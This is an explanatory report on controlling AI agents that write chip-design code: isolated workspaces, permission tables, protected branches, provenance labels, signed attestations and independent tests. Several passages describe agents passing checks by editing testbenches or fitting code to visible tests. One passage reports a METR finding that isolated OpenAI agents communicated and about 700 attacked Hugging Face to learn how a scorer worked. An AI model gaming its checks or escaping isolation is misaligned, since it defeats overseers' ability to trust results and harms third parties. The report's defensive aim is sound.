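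Neither arrangement protects the tests. The RTL-BenchMT agent can edit testbenches and task descriptions as well as RTL, which suits its job of correcting benchmarks. But a design agent with the same permissions could make the FIFO pass without fixing it, by changing the testbench to expect the signal at seven items.

### Separate workspaces and limited files

Yu and colleagues' agent, which reached 100% on several benchmarks, worked in a git worktree, a separate working copy of a project under git version control. In each round, it edited the files and ran an evaluator. If the new version passed, the system saved it with the evaluator's result; otherwise, it logged the failure. An engineer can therefore replay the whole search, including the failed attempts.

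A worktree keeps unfinished edits out of everyone else's copy, but a program running inside it can usually still reach other files on the same machine. To prevent that, the organisation needs to run the program in a container, or under a user account without permission to open those files.

Bhadra used much tighter limits for eight tasks in which agents had to improve an existing design. The agents had seven commands, which let them list files, read a file, overwrite the one design file, run lint, run a simulation, run synthesis with timing analysis, and declare the work finished. They had no shell and could not create, delete or rename files. Each task also had limits on tokens (the units of text a model processes), time and tool calls.

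Two of these limits were weaker than they looked. Bhadra discloses that the rule confining agents to reading the design directory was not in force during the reported runs. The program checked the budget only between calls, so one long call could exceed it. Before relying on a limit, an organisation should try to break it, for example by having the agent request the hidden tests and confirming that the system refuses.

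### Keeping agents away from their own checks

An agent that has to pass a test can do so by changing the test. Published accounts of hardware work do not appear to include a confirmed case of this, but Bhadra saw the incentive and ruled that any change to the testbench, formal properties, timing constraints or task description would immediately disqualify the agent. An agent making a circuit smaller or faster has no legitimate reason to change those files, so nobody has to judge borderline cases.

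Isolation of AI agents has failed outside chip design. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were communicating with one another during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, although the company had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

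Even an agent that doesn't change the tests can fit its code to them. Yu and colleagues gave their agent the simulator's messages and failure traces after every round, which helped it find real faults, but they warn that an agent with this information may pass the visible tests without implementing the specification. If the FIFO's testbench writes items but never reads any, a circuit that raises "almost full" after the sixth write will pass. In use, that circuit would also raise "almost full" after six writes and six reads, when the buffer is empty.

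Yu and colleagues propose two sets of checks. The agent would get detailed feedback from the first set while it works. The second set would stay hidden until the final decision and could include randomised tests, an independent reference model or a formal equivalence check. This would give the agent the information it needs for debugging without letting it tailor its code to the final checks.

A complete ban on changing tests suits optimisation better than bug repair. Some bugs in HWE-Bench needed matching changes to verification files. In such cases, the agent can propose the test change separately. The test's owner then checks the change against the specification and accepts or rejects it before anyone uses it to judge the new RTL.

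### Protected branches and reviewable changes

Version-control systems let people work on parallel copies, called branches, of a project. If the main branch is protected, the server rejects any change that lacks the required test results and approvals. An agent can then save any number of versions on its own branch without altering the design that everyone else uses. The server can also route approvals by folder, sending specification changes to the architect and test changes to the verification lead. These rules fail if the agent's account can approve changes or edit the protection settings.

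Limits on the size of a change keep review manageable. Sigasi's *The Hugging Face incident* argues that generating more code is not progress if neither people nor machines can keep up with reviewing it. Sigasi sells a tool that isolates an agent's proposed change, checks it against the rest of the project and shows an engineer what it affects. The company says its tool "knows if it is correct or not", but concedes in the same article that the tool does not replace simulation, formal verification or sign-off. The more modest claim is the credible one, because checking whether a change fits the project's structure cannot establish when the "almost full" signal should rise.

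Line count is a crude way to limit the size of a change, because a hundred new lines in one isolated block may be safer than a single edit to a definition that forty blocks share. Formal tools allow a better measure based on the cone of influence, which is all the logic that can affect the signals in an assertion. A team can compare each assertion's cone with the edited code to see which assertions the change could affect.

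Cohen and Chibani, in *Formal Verification Scope Analysis After a Design Change*, set out how to do this. The text is an answer that the AI model Claude Sonnet 5 gave to their question, so a team should confirm its statements about commercial tools with the vendors. The method starts from a record of the last accepted design, including the status of every proof and the reason for every assumption. A change can then affect an assertion in three ways, shown here for the FIFO's "almost full" assertion:

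| Where the change falls | FIFO example | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the cone | The memory that holds the items | Keep the earlier proof |
| Inside the cone | The logic that updates the count | Run the proof again |
| On a signal that the assertion names | The `almost_full` line itself | Run the proof again and review the assertion's wording |

The analysis follows connections in the code and cannot check whether an assertion still expresses the right requirement. Suppose an agent enlarges the FIFO from eight slots to sixteen, but both the RTL and the assertion still use a threshold of six. The tool flags the assertion, and the proof runs again and passes, but the signal now rises with ten slots free instead of two.

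Assumptions can go out of date in the same way. In Cohen and Chibani's FIFO example, a proof assumes that a write and a read never happen at the same time when the buffer is full, because another circuit prevents it. The new design puts the write and read sides on different clocks. This edit does not touch the logic behind the assumption, so the analysis would skip the assumption. But signals now take extra time to cross between the clocks, so the other circuit may no longer prevent the overlap. The analysis reduces rechecking, but an engineer still has to compare the assertions and assumptions with the specification.

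### A permission table for the FIFO

The following table is a constructed example. It gives permissions to an agent whose task is to repair the FIFO's "almost full" signal.

| | The agent may do this alone | The agent may propose it, and a named engineer decides | Only people may do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | The FIFO's RTL file, in its own workspace | New tests, changes to existing tests or assertions | The specification, the list of waivers |
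| Run | Lint, simulation and formal proofs, through fixed commands | Synthesis with the project's settings | Changes to tool settings or branch protection |
| Read | The FIFO's specification, code, visible tests and failure logs | Code of neighbouring blocks | The foundry's design kit, the hidden final tests |
| Decide | Which fix to try next, when to give up | Whether the fix enters the main branch | Waivers, interface changes, sign-off |

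The agent can find and correct the wrong comparison, then rerun the checks, without waiting for anyone. If it concludes that the testbench is wrong, it has to propose a change and leave the existing test in place. The verification engineer then reads "two or fewer slots free" in the specification and decides which threshold is right.

Waivers get the strictest treatment because each one switches off a warning. Under this table, Siemens' lint agent could apply a fix in its workspace, but an engineer would have to write any waiver.

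The table would need changes for a different task. An agent that writes tests should be able to write to a test folder but not to the RTL, because it could otherwise alter the design to suit its tests. An agent that only explains failures needs no permission to write design files.

### Confidential data

Limits on what an AI tool may read protect other companies' secrets as well as the organisation's own. A foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies, gives its customers a process design kit under a non-disclosure agreement. The kit contains the rules and component models for the foundry's factory. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Building AI Without Guardrails*, Alexander Petr of Keysight EDA, which sells design software, says customers now feed these kits into AI models, although the agreements do not explain how to handle such use. He knows of no legal precedent.

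Petr describes the same problem with the manuals and interface documents of design tools. The licences often restrict reverse engineering but generally do not mention AI. In his experience, companies guard their own designs rigorously but take less care with others' material. This is one executive's account, without figures, and his employer owns some of the material at stake. But a contract that does not mention AI may still forbid disclosure to third parties, and sending a file to a model on another company's servers may count as disclosure.

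Running the model on the organisation's own computers reduces that risk, but the foundry or tool vendor must still trust the customer to configure the system so that nothing leaks back to the model's developer. Sylvain Guilley of Secure-IC, a Cadence company, points out that an engineer in France who uses a foreign tool may own the output even though the data has travelled to another country, which can raise export questions.

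These questions will become more urgent as models begin to operate design tools directly. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* reports a September 2026 agreement to develop a model that does this with Synopsys' tools. The model will run on infrastructure hosted by OpenAI, so a customer will have to establish which design files may go there before deciding which tasks to hand over.

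Architecture 2.0 recommends sorting data by what may leave the organisation, what must stay local and what a summary may reveal, and then specifying which AI tools may read each class. This barely restricts work on the FIFO, because an agent can write and simulate the RTL without the foundry's design kit. Synthesis for the actual manufacturing process needs the foundry's cell library, but a separate tool environment, like the one in RTL-BenchMT, could run the synthesis and return only the area and timing. The organisation would also have to filter the logs, which can contain confidential details.

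Secrecy can also weaken a check. If an agent bases a power estimate on confidential models that the reviewer isn't allowed to see, the reviewer has no way to find an error. At least one person with the authority to reject the result therefore needs access to the evidence behind it.

### Do tight limits remove the benefit?

In three of the eight tasks in Bhadra's experiment, an equivalence check had to confirm that the improved circuit still behaved like the original. None of the seven models completed any of these tasks. The check's limits may be partly responsible, because it could not handle retiming, a standard way to speed up a circuit by moving its registers. It also ran out of time on four attempts. Bhadra has no reference solution that satisfies both the check and the target, so the tasks may have been impossible under those rules.

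A looser rule, by contrast, let through a circuit with much worse timing. One task asked agents to shrink a filter circuit by at least 30%, and Bhadra did not require the equivalence check for it. Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the area by about 45% and passed the simulation tests, but the new circuit's timing was 1.555 nanoseconds worse, a serious loss against clock periods of 10 to 20 nanoseconds.

Yu and colleagues' results suggest that an agent can have a lot of freedom if every result is checked. Their agent worked without human help, and its many failed attempts used up only computing time because the evaluator kept them out of the accepted versions. The full benchmark set took about 210 million tokens, about 91% of them repeated input, which providers charge less for.

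Their evaluator worked as a filter. The agent could try anything inside its workspace, but only passing results went forward. A ban prevents the attempt. Some open projects, for example, ban all AI-written code. Suppose an agent submits 100 fixes, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and the tests pass 95% of the right fixes and catch 90% of the wrong ones. The filter lets through 76 right fixes and two wrong ones. At 20 minutes each, an engineer needs 26 hours to review them. A ban keeps out the agent's wrong fixes and saves the review time, but the team has to write all the fixes itself.

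Two wrong fixes in 78 may be acceptable for RTL that will still go through simulation, formal proofs and integration tests. The same error rate would be unacceptable for waivers, because a waiver suppresses the problem in later checks. Filters therefore suit actions that are easy to reverse and that a good check can assess, while bans suit actions that cannot be undone or would change the filter itself, such as editing the hidden tests or the branch protection.

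An organisation can also make a filter faster or more accurate instead of loosening it. Architecture 2.0 argues that an automated process can run only as fast as quick, independent checks can clear its results. If the FIFO's proof takes a minute, the agent can try a new version every minute, but if an engineer had to approve every edit, the agent would be idle for most of the day. People's time is better spent on the interface changes and waivers that no program can judge. They will have to defend that time, because a design team that has finished ten times faster will want to move on, as Jason Oberg of Arteris told Semiconductor Engineering.

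## How can AI-assisted design code be labelled and traced?

Ordinary development records don't show how code was produced. Git stores who committed a change, and the test server stores whether a set of checks passed. The TODO Group, a network of companies' open-source offices, illustrates the gap with a bug fix that an agent proposes and an engineer merges after the checks pass. Several months later, an auditor or a customer wants to know whether a person or a model wrote the fix, what instructions the model had, and who reviewed the result.

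A chip company may need this provenance long before an auditor asks for it. Suppose its engineers discover, shortly before tapeout, that one version of a model tends to write code that clears stored inputs during reset, the error that Zhang and colleagues described. The engineers now need to find every block that version worked on. Labels on the changes can identify those blocks, and a fuller record helps the engineers decide which ones need new tests.

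### Labels in the commit message

Each saved change in git is a commit, and each commit has a message that describes it. The message can end with trailers, which are lines made up of a keyword, a colon and a value. Many projects already use the trailer `Signed-off-by:`, with which a person certifies the right to submit the code. For AI tools the usual trailer is `Assisted-by:`, and CIRCT, a project that builds compilers for hardware languages, gives this example:

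`Assisted-by: Claude Code:claude-sonnet-4-6`

The label gives the tool first, then the model. Because the format is fixed, engineers can search for it. For example, `git log --grep="claude-sonnet-4-6"` lists every commit whose message names that model.

Open hardware projects disagree about whether to require such a label, and about how much AI-written code to accept in the first place:

| Project | What it makes | Label | Submissions by agents | Main reason |
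|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan | A security chip | Encouraged for significant blocks of generated code | A human must submit every contribution | Reviewers can look for faults typical of AI |
| CIRCT | Compilers for hardware languages | Tool and model, even for small contributions | Not allowed without human approval | Openness, and respect for reviewers' time |
| Chisel | A hardware design language | Tool and model, whatever the size | Not allowed without human approval | Same as CIRCT, whose policy it adapted |
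| LibreLane | Software that turns RTL into a layout | Tool, model name and version | Refused | Volunteers have little time for review |
| YosysHQ | Synthesis and verification tools | Full prompt in the commit message, for rare exceptions | Refused, along with most AI-generated code | Engineers must understand and control the code |

OpenTitan has the most permissive policy. By default, reviewers should treat AI-generated code like any other code. The person who submits it must have reviewed and understood it, and takes full responsibility for it by signing off. The project encourages submitters to disclose AI use because reviewers who know the code's origin can look for AI-specific failures.

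CIRCT and Chisel require contributors to label everything that contains AI-generated content. Both also require that a contribution be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. They forbid contributors from passing a reviewer's comments to a model without personally understanding and addressing them, since the reviewer would then be talking to the model through the contributor.

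The reviewers' workload shaped LibreLane's *Large Language Model Contribution Policy* even more. Its maintainers, mostly volunteers, describe spending at least an hour on code that they could not merge. They concede that a complete ban would be burdensome and probably unenforceable, so they accept labelled code that a human mainly wrote and reject code produced by agents. LibreLane also does not allow `Co-authored-by:` trailers that name a model, because authorship carries legal responsibility that only a human can bear.

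In its *Interim LLM Policy*, YosysHQ asks people not to submit AI-generated code, because its engineers regard their tools as critical infrastructure and want to keep a shared understanding of how the tools work. It makes exceptions when a task is so simple, and the prompt so specific, that different models would write almost the same code. It also generally allows "AI assisted" code, without asking for a label, if the contributor will defend every choice in it as their own. The strictest of the five policies can therefore still let in AI-influenced code with no record that AI was used.

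The CVA6 processor core project received a similar flood of submissions. In December 2025, Quévremont (2025) added a rule against AI assistants submitting changes, after a series of requests generated by Claude Code overwhelmed the reviewers. He noted that the project still needed a technical way to enforce it. Denying an account permission to submit works even if whoever runs the agent hasn't read the rule.

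Of the five projects in the table, only OpenTitan develops a chip. The others make tools, and a label on a synthesis tool's code doesn't show who wrote the RTL the tool processes. LibreLane explicitly allows users to design their own chips with language models. A chip company can adopt the trailer from these projects, but it has to write its own rules for RTL, testbenches, assertions and constraints.

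### A label for reviewers is a poor tracing system

CIRCT and Chisel derive their policies from that of LLVM, a large compiler project. LLVM states that its labels are meant to help reviewers and "not to track which parts of LLVM are generated". Its policy therefore has several features that would be defects in a tracing system. Contributors need to label only "substantial" amounts of generated content, and they may put the label in either the commit message or the merge request description. The description is usually stored on the hosting site, so a copy of the code may not include it.

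Labelling only large changes is good enough for a reviewer. If a 600-line change is labelled, the reviewer knows to ask the contributor how it works, and an unlabelled three-line change takes little time to read. Someone tracing code from a faulty model version also needs the small changes labelled. CIRCT requires this, but its trailer covers a whole commit and does not show which lines came from the model.

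An organisation therefore has to decide first what it wants to trace. To find every block that model version 2.1 changed, it needs a label on every commit that includes the model version and is stored where it will survive copying. None of the trailers in the table would let it find every line whose threshold came from version 1.3 of the specification.

A company should also define the label's format in its own rules, because an outside definition can be removed. From June 2026, Trusted Firmware's *AI Policy* (2025) recommended that contributors follow the `Assisted-by:` format in the Linux kernel's guidance. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* defined that format as giving the agent, the model version and any specialised analysis tools. The kernel's developers have since removed that definition, so Trusted Firmware's policy refers to guidance that is no longer there.

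### What a useful record holds

A commit trailer is too short to hold the evidence behind a change. According to Architecture 2.0, a simulation result becomes evidence only when someone also records the simulator version, configuration, random seed, assumptions, failures and acceptance criterion. For synthesis, the record must include the technology assumptions, constraints, tool versions, warnings and the baseline for comparison.

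For AI-written RTL, the record must also identify the model and its version, the prompt, the version of the specification and the exact code the model produced. The prompt shows what the model was asked to do, but running it again may give different code, as the TODO Group points out. Simulation is easier to repeat. A seed fixes the sequence of random inputs, so an engineer can normally rerun a failing test exactly with the same seed, code, testbench, settings and simulator version.

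Suppose an agent repairs the faulty comparison behind the FIFO's "almost full" signal. An invented commit message could read:

```
fifo: raise almost_full when two slots are free

The signal rose at seven stored items instead of six.

Requirement: FIFO-7, specification 1.3
Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:example-model-2.1
Provenance: records/fifo-0142.json
Signed-off-by: Ana Duarte
```

The third trailer points to a record, which could contain the following:

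| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | `fifo.sv`, with a hash that identifies this exact version |
| Model and agent | example-model-2.1, run by ExampleAgent 3.0 |
| Prompt | Full text, including the project's standing instructions to agents |
| Inputs | Specification 1.3, the old `fifo.sv`, the visible testbench, one failure log |
| Authorship | Agent: the comparison in line 42. Duarte: the comment above it |
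| Author of the testbench | Karl Meyer, without AI |
| Tools | Name, version and settings of the lint program, simulator and formal tool |
| Seeds | 1001 to 1200 |
| Results | No lint warnings; 200 of 200 simulations passed; assertion proved |
| Assumptions in the proof | The sender never writes to a full buffer |
| Failed attempts | One: `count == 6`, which went low again at seven items |
| Accepted by | Ana Duarte, who compared the threshold with requirement FIFO-7 |

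Passing a testbench is weaker evidence that a design is correct when it follows many failed attempts. Suppose a testbench has a 90% chance of catching each wrong version, independently of the others. If an agent submits ten wrong versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the record keeps only the version that passed, reviewers can't tell whether it was the first attempt or the fortieth.

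Architecture 2.0 describes a public dispute in which such gaps mattered. In 2021 researchers reported in *Nature* that a learning system could place the blocks of a chip as well as human experts, in far less time. Other groups challenged the baselines, the released code and whether anyone could reproduce the procedure. Both sides accepted that the model had run, but they disagreed about what it had been compared with and under which conditions. Exact tool versions, settings and seeds would have narrowed that disagreement.

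People are unlikely to fill in twelve fields by hand for a one-character change. The program that runs the agent can write nearly all of the record because it already handles the prompt, files, tool calls and results. People have to record that they accepted the change and why, and who or what wrote any part that the program did not capture. Prompts and logs can contain confidential material, so the limits on what an AI tool may read should also govern who may read its records.

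### Signed attestations

Anyone who can write to the folder containing an ordinary record file can alter the record later. A signed attestation makes such a change detectable. A program computes a hash of the RTL file, a short string that in practice changes if even one character of the file changes. It then writes a statement linking the hash to facts such as the model used, the tests passed and the person who approved the result, and signs the statement with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since.

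A customer who receives the FIFO can hash the file and compare the result with the attestation. If someone has changed `>=` back to `>`, the hashes will not match. The attestation can be stored in the same repository as the code, so it moves with the code to a new host and the customer can check it offline.

Software companies already use many of the tools needed to label and trace code. The TODO Group describes in-toto and SLSA, which provide ways to record how software was built, and Sigstore, which signs those records. The records may not show which model was used, what instructions it was given or how closely a person reviewed its output. A proposed AI bill of materials would add these facts to the existing list of a product's components, but its scope and format are not yet settled.

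OpenFab, an experimental open-source project that the TODO Group discussed in June 2026, turns a request in ordinary language into a specification with machine-checkable acceptance criteria, writes the code and runs the checks. If the code passes, OpenFab produces a signed attestation. The agent's standing instructions are kept in a version-controlled file, so a reviewer can see which rules applied at the time. OpenFab can also require approval from a set number of people, for example two out of five, so that no one can merge their own work alone.

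The signature identifies who made the statement but doesn't prove that it is true. If the agent holds the key, it can sign a result for a test that was never run. The test server should therefore hold the key and attest only to results it has produced. OpenFab has a subtler problem because it derives both the code and the acceptance criteria from one request. If it misreads the request, the attestation is still valid, and only the people who approve the change have a chance to notice the error.

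Tracing chip design code is harder than tracing most software because evidence about one block comes from several simulators, formal tools and physical design programs, many of them proprietary. Architecture 2.0 calls current provenance tracking across these tools informal and error-prone, and lists cryptographically linking their results as an open research problem. A company can sign its RTL and test results today, but it probably won't find a ready-made system for linking signatures from specification to layout.

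### Tracing each line to a requirement

Labels and attestations record how a line came into the design. An engineer reviewing `count >= 6` would also want to know why the number is six. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026) describes a system that records this reason as it generates the code.

The system first uses a model to translate the written requirements into a contract, a formal description of what the circuit must do. Each clause includes a reference to the requirement it came from. The system then turns the contract into a program in small steps, using 26 basic rules called refinement laws. When a step needs a design decision, such as a condition or a value, the model only proposes that decision. Ordinary software applies the step only after Dafny, a program verifier, has checked that it preserves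 the contract. If the proof fails, the model tries again or the system goes back to an earlier step.

The paper's worked example is a circuit that finds the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers, a and b. The contract requires the greatest common divisor of the two registers to stay the same throughout. The model proposes three cases: a is larger, b is larger, or they are equal. Dafny confirms that these cover every possibility. For the first case, the model proposes replacing a with a − b, and Dafny proves that this keeps the divisor unchanged. Starting from 12 and 8, the circuit goes to 4 and 8, then to 4 and 4, and the answer is 4.

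When the program is complete, a compiler translates it into SystemVerilog, Verilog or VHDL and records which program statement and refinement law produced each line of RTL. An engineer can trace the subtraction to the step that introduced it, then follow the contract clause back to the sentence in the specification.

For the FIFO, such a trace would make the misreading of "two or fewer" easier to find, though it would not prevent it. The wrong threshold would appear in one short clause of the contract, next to a reference to requirement FIFO-7. A reviewer could compare the clause with the requirement without reading any RTL.

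Li and colleagues tested the method on 236 problems from VerilogEval, RTLLM and ChipBench, using only the self-contained modules from ChipBench. They had found defects in 26 of the problems, which left 210 sound ones. With Gemini 4 Argon, and without access to the benchmarks' own tests, the method solved 201 of the 210. A single request per problem to the same model solved 200, and MAGE, an agent system that writes its own testbench, solved 202. The pass rates were almost the same, so the method's benefit is the proof and the trace it provides. It used 2.6 million tokens in total, compared with 0.2 million for the single requests.

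The defective problems better show what the trace can do. In nine of them, the behaviour described in the written task conflicted with the behaviour the testbench checked for. The method failed the testbench on all nine because it followed the written task. In eight others, the task was ambiguous. When Li and colleagues requested five different designs for each of these, at least two of the five behaved differently from each other, which exposed the missing decision before anyone relied on a design.

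The modules were small, and the study did not test whether the trace helps engineers review code or find faults faster. People still have to confirm that the contract matches what the customer meant. The method handles one clock at a time, so engineers would have to split the FIFO with separate sender and receiver clocks into single-clock parts. The proof covers the program before its final translation into RTL, so users must trust the translator. For now the method is a promising way to write well-specified blocks, but it cannot trace the large body of RTL that companies already own.

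### Undeclared use

The best evidence on how labels work in practice comes from the Linux kernel, which required them for part of 2026. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites a count by the news site LWN, which found an `Assisted-by:` trailer on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in kernel version 7.3, or about 10%. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models.

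If Airlie's 90% guess about people also held for individual changes, about 16,680 changes would have involved AI, and only one in nine of those would have been labelled. About 14,800 of the 16,649 unlabelled changes would also have involved AI, so a missing label would have lowered the chance that a change involved AI only from 90% to 89%. The exact figures mean little because they rest on a guess about people, but even at 50%, four out of five changes involving AI would have been unlabelled.

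Some contributors had never read the rule. Others knew it but kept quiet, partly because they feared a backlash, and few maintainers asked. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, told the annual meeting of senior developers in October that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it, and they agreed to drop it.

A company has more control than an open project. It can give each agent its own account, have software add the trailer, and set the server to reject any commit from that account that lacks the trailer. These controls still miss a few lines that an engineer copies from a chatbot into an ordinary editor. Engineers may leave the label off if they expect it to bring blame, so managers should not count labels in performance reviews.

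A required disclosure also works better than an optional label. Thomas Gleixner, a kernel developer, half-jokingly suggested a `Not-assisted-by:` tag. A company could require every commit to state either which model helped or that none did. An empty field would then count as missing information, and the server could refuse the commit until someone filled it in.

### Mixed authorship and human edits

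A label that records only that AI was used does not distinguish a translated comment from a generated state machine. In the kernel debate, one developer proposed adding a note on how the model had helped, with examples ranging from translating the commit message to writing everything. Brauner (2026) replied that the general rule should be dropped and that each part of the kernel should set its own. Avocado, a software testing project, asks contributors in its *Policy for AI-Generated Code* to estimate what percentage of the contribution a model generated.

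A label on AI-assisted RTL can show reviewers where to look if it describes what the model did, such as "chose the threshold" or "wrote the reset logic". The percentage of code the model wrote is a poor measure of its effect on the design. One character in a 200-line FIFO file is far less than 1% of the text, but it can determine whether the chip loses data.

Later edits can also obscure who wrote a line. Git's blame function shows which commit last changed each line. Suppose an agent writes the FIFO and an engineer then renames a signal that appears in 40 lines. Blame now shows the engineer's commit for those lines, which has no AI label, although the logic is still the agent's. The original commit remains in the history, but someone has to look for it. Similarly, if an agent reformats a file that an engineer wrote, the agent can appear to be its author.

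It is therefore safer to treat the label as part of a block's history. Once a model has contributed to the FIFO, the block's record should show this until someone replaces the relevant logic, no matter how many people edit it in the meantime.

Developers also disagree about how much detail to collect. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the model's name in the kernel's label with the single word "LLM", because naming models gave their makers free advertising and added little useful information. Theodore Ts'o, quoted in Carvalho Chehab (2026), noted that some developers use unreleased models whose names are not public. Neither objection has much force inside a company, because its records need not be public and it may later have to find the code that a faulty model version produced.

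### Lost labels and weak detection

Labels can disappear long before the chip is manufactured. Corbet's note on Brauner's patch mentions a kernel maintainer who removed `Assisted-by:` trailers before applying changes. Merging several commits into one can also remove the trailers if nobody copies them across. A server that refuses merges with missing trailers can prevent both kinds of loss.

Synthesis causes a larger loss of traceability. The synthesis tool reads the RTL but not its commit history. It also merges, simplifies and removes logic, so one gate may implement several lines written by different authors. Li and colleagues' map links requirements to lines of RTL but does not extend to gates.

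Companies also buy many blocks from suppliers, who may deliver encrypted RTL, a netlist or a finished layout without any commit history. The buyer can ask the supplier for a signed attestation with a hash of the delivered package and a summary of how AI tools contributed. For its own blocks, a company can record the hash of each stage's input, so that the netlist's record identifies the exact RTL and the layout's record identifies the exact netlist. These records link whole versions of the design but do not identify the author of an individual gate.

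The OpenHW Group's contribution guidelines for CVA6 ask contributors to make each new feature optional, switch it off by default and mark all of its code with parameters. These parameters leave a trace in the RTL itself, so maintainers can find and remove the whole feature if nobody maintains it. They call this the "parachute" rule. It applies to all new features and was not written specifically for AI, but a company could use the same technique for a large AI-written addition. It does not suit bug fixes such as the FIFO fix, because switching the fix off would bring the fault back.

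Reading the code is a poor substitute for a missing label. LibreLane lists signs that its maintainers have seen in AI-written submissions, including duplicated functions, wordy comments and untested fixes that ignore their context. It also acknowledges that maintainers cannot always identify AI-written code, and asks them to assume good faith. The signs are drawn from experience and have no measured error rate, and careless people produce them too. Code as short as a correct `>=` has no recognisable style. An organisation that did not record the code's origin at the time should mark it as unknown and decide what to test on other grounds.

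### Copyright and licences

Human sign-off has a legal purpose as well as a technical one. OpenTitan's contributors accept a licence agreement when they sign off, and the project notes that an AI tool cannot accept one because it has no legal personality. The Linux kernel's current *AI Coding Assistants* documentation forbids AI agents from adding `Signed-off-by:` trailers for the same reason. The person submitting the code must review it, certify the right to contribute it and make sure its licence is compatible with the kernel's.

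OpenTitan based its policy on the Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development*. Before submitting AI output, contributors must check that the tool's terms of use do not restrict the output in ways that conflict with the project's licence, and that they have permission to use any copyrighted code in it that belongs to someone else. Trusted Firmware adds that contributors should credit the owner of that code and state its licence. It also mentions that some AI tools can suppress output that resembles existing code, or flag the resemblance and show which licence applies.

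The LLVM project warns that regenerating copyrighted material with an AI tool does not remove the copyright, and it removes offending contributions. A chip company cannot remove copied code from a chip after tapeout, so it needs to know before manufacture if a model has reproduced a supplier's licensed FIFO. A similarity report in the provenance record is an easy precaution. OpenSSL, which maintains widely used encryption software, requires both an `Assisted-by:` trailer and a signed contributor agreement for non-trivial AI-created code, and cites the integrity of its licence as one reason.

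Ownership of AI-written code is a separate matter. The US Copyright Office's guidance, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), lets people who use AI claim copyright in "their own contributions" to a work. Someone who combines human and generated text should claim the human-written parts, and can also claim a creative selection or arrangement of the combined text. An engineer who wrote the FIFO and let an agent repair one line would have little trouble claiming copyright. If an agent wrote the whole block from a short prompt, the company may have much less to claim in the United States.

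A company that cannot separate AI-generated code from human-written code will find it harder to describe accurately what it owns. LPAR, a personal blog, makes the stronger claim that without labels nobody could claim copyright in the Linux kernel or enforce its licence, but the passage it quotes does not support this. The passage explains what an applicant should claim, and does not cancel protection for human-written code that sits beside unlabelled AI output. LPAR also acknowledges that courts have not settled the law.

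Copyright may not matter for very small changes. YosysHQ argues that it does not apply when a fix is the only reasonable way to correct a bug, such as changing `>` to `>=`, because there is no room for creativity. Larger blocks carry more risk. LWN expects the court battles over AI-generated code to take years, but maintainers have to accept or reject patches now. A record of the prompt, the model and the human edits takes little effort to keep and would be hard to reconstruct later for a court.

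### Does origin matter if all code faces the same checks?

The kernel's developers argued for months about whether to keep the label. In July 2026, Layton proposed removing it because many people ignored it and nobody had explained what the data was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior developer, objected in Layton's thread that he wanted the label so he could review the code accordingly. By October he too supported removal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*.

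Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, thinks that contributors must understand their code and that their choice of tools doesn't matter. Laurent Pinchart, a developer, wanted some form of required disclosure. Linux Stans reports that Torvalds sarcastically told him that if tools were a measure of competence, the kernel should ban compilers and make everyone write assembly language. Pinchart argued that people learn from a rule what the project expects, even if some of them cheat.

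An earlier case supports Pinchart. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews, the developer Sasha Levin submitted a kernel patch in 2025 without disclosing that a language model had written all of it. Reviewers accepted the patch, and it made the kernel slower. Torvalds admitted that it had not been properly reviewed, partly because it had no label. This one case cannot show that a label would have exposed the fault, and no published trial appears to have tested whether reviewers find more errors in RTL when they know that a model wrote it.

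In its final decision, the kernel project dropped its rule about who wrote the code, but maintainers still want to know how a patch came about. Contributors should explain this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, and leave it out of the permanent change log. Reviewers still get the information, but it loses most of its value for tracing. In its current guidance, the project also tells AI assistants to state explicitly when they could not build or test a fix.

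Torvalds' comparison with compilers works less well for chips. Design teams record which version of a synthesis tool they used, because a fault in that version could affect every netlist it produced. They should record the version of an AI model for the same reason.

Knowing whether a model or an engineer wrote the code is useful even when all code goes through the same checks, because those checks don't catch every fault. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote a register block can look for the kind of security gap that Chen and colleagues found in otherwise working code. This doesn't justify easier tests for code that engineers wrote themselves, because people also make mistakes such as typing `>` when they mean `>=`.

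Reviewers also need a record of who wrote each file to judge how strong the evidence from a passed test is. A pass on Karl Meyer's testbench is stronger evidence than a pass on one that the agent wrote for its own code, yet the two test reports would look the same.

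## Why must the checks be independent of the tool that wrote the code?

A test compares a design with someone's idea of what it should do. Karl Meyer took that idea from the specification, but an agent that tests its own code takes it from the same reading of the specification that produced the code. If that reading is wrong, the test contains the same error as the design, so a pass is no evidence that either one meets the specification.

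The agent that read "two or fewer" free slots as "fewer than two" gave both the FIFO and its testbench a threshold of seven items instead of six. Side by side, the two never disagree:

| Items stored | Free slots | Correct signal | Agent's design | Agent's test expects | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Low | Low | Low | Pass |
| 6 | 2 | High | Low | Low | Pass |
| 7 | 1 | High | High | High | Pass |
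| 8 | 0 | High | High | High | Pass |

The design and the test are both wrong only at six items. More simulation does not help, because even in a million random runs, the design's output and the test's expected value would both be low every time the count was six.

The agent's testbench can catch slips where the code departs from the agent's reading of the specification, such as `>` for `>=`, but it can't catch a mistake in that reading. This gap is serious because in about six out of seven of the faulty designs that Zhang and colleagues classified, the model had adequate command of the language but started from the wrong idea of the circuit.

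Two different models can also make the same mistake. Kong and colleagues trace both of the late pulse detectors in their study to the same misreading. If one model had written the design and the other the testbench, the late signal would probably have passed.

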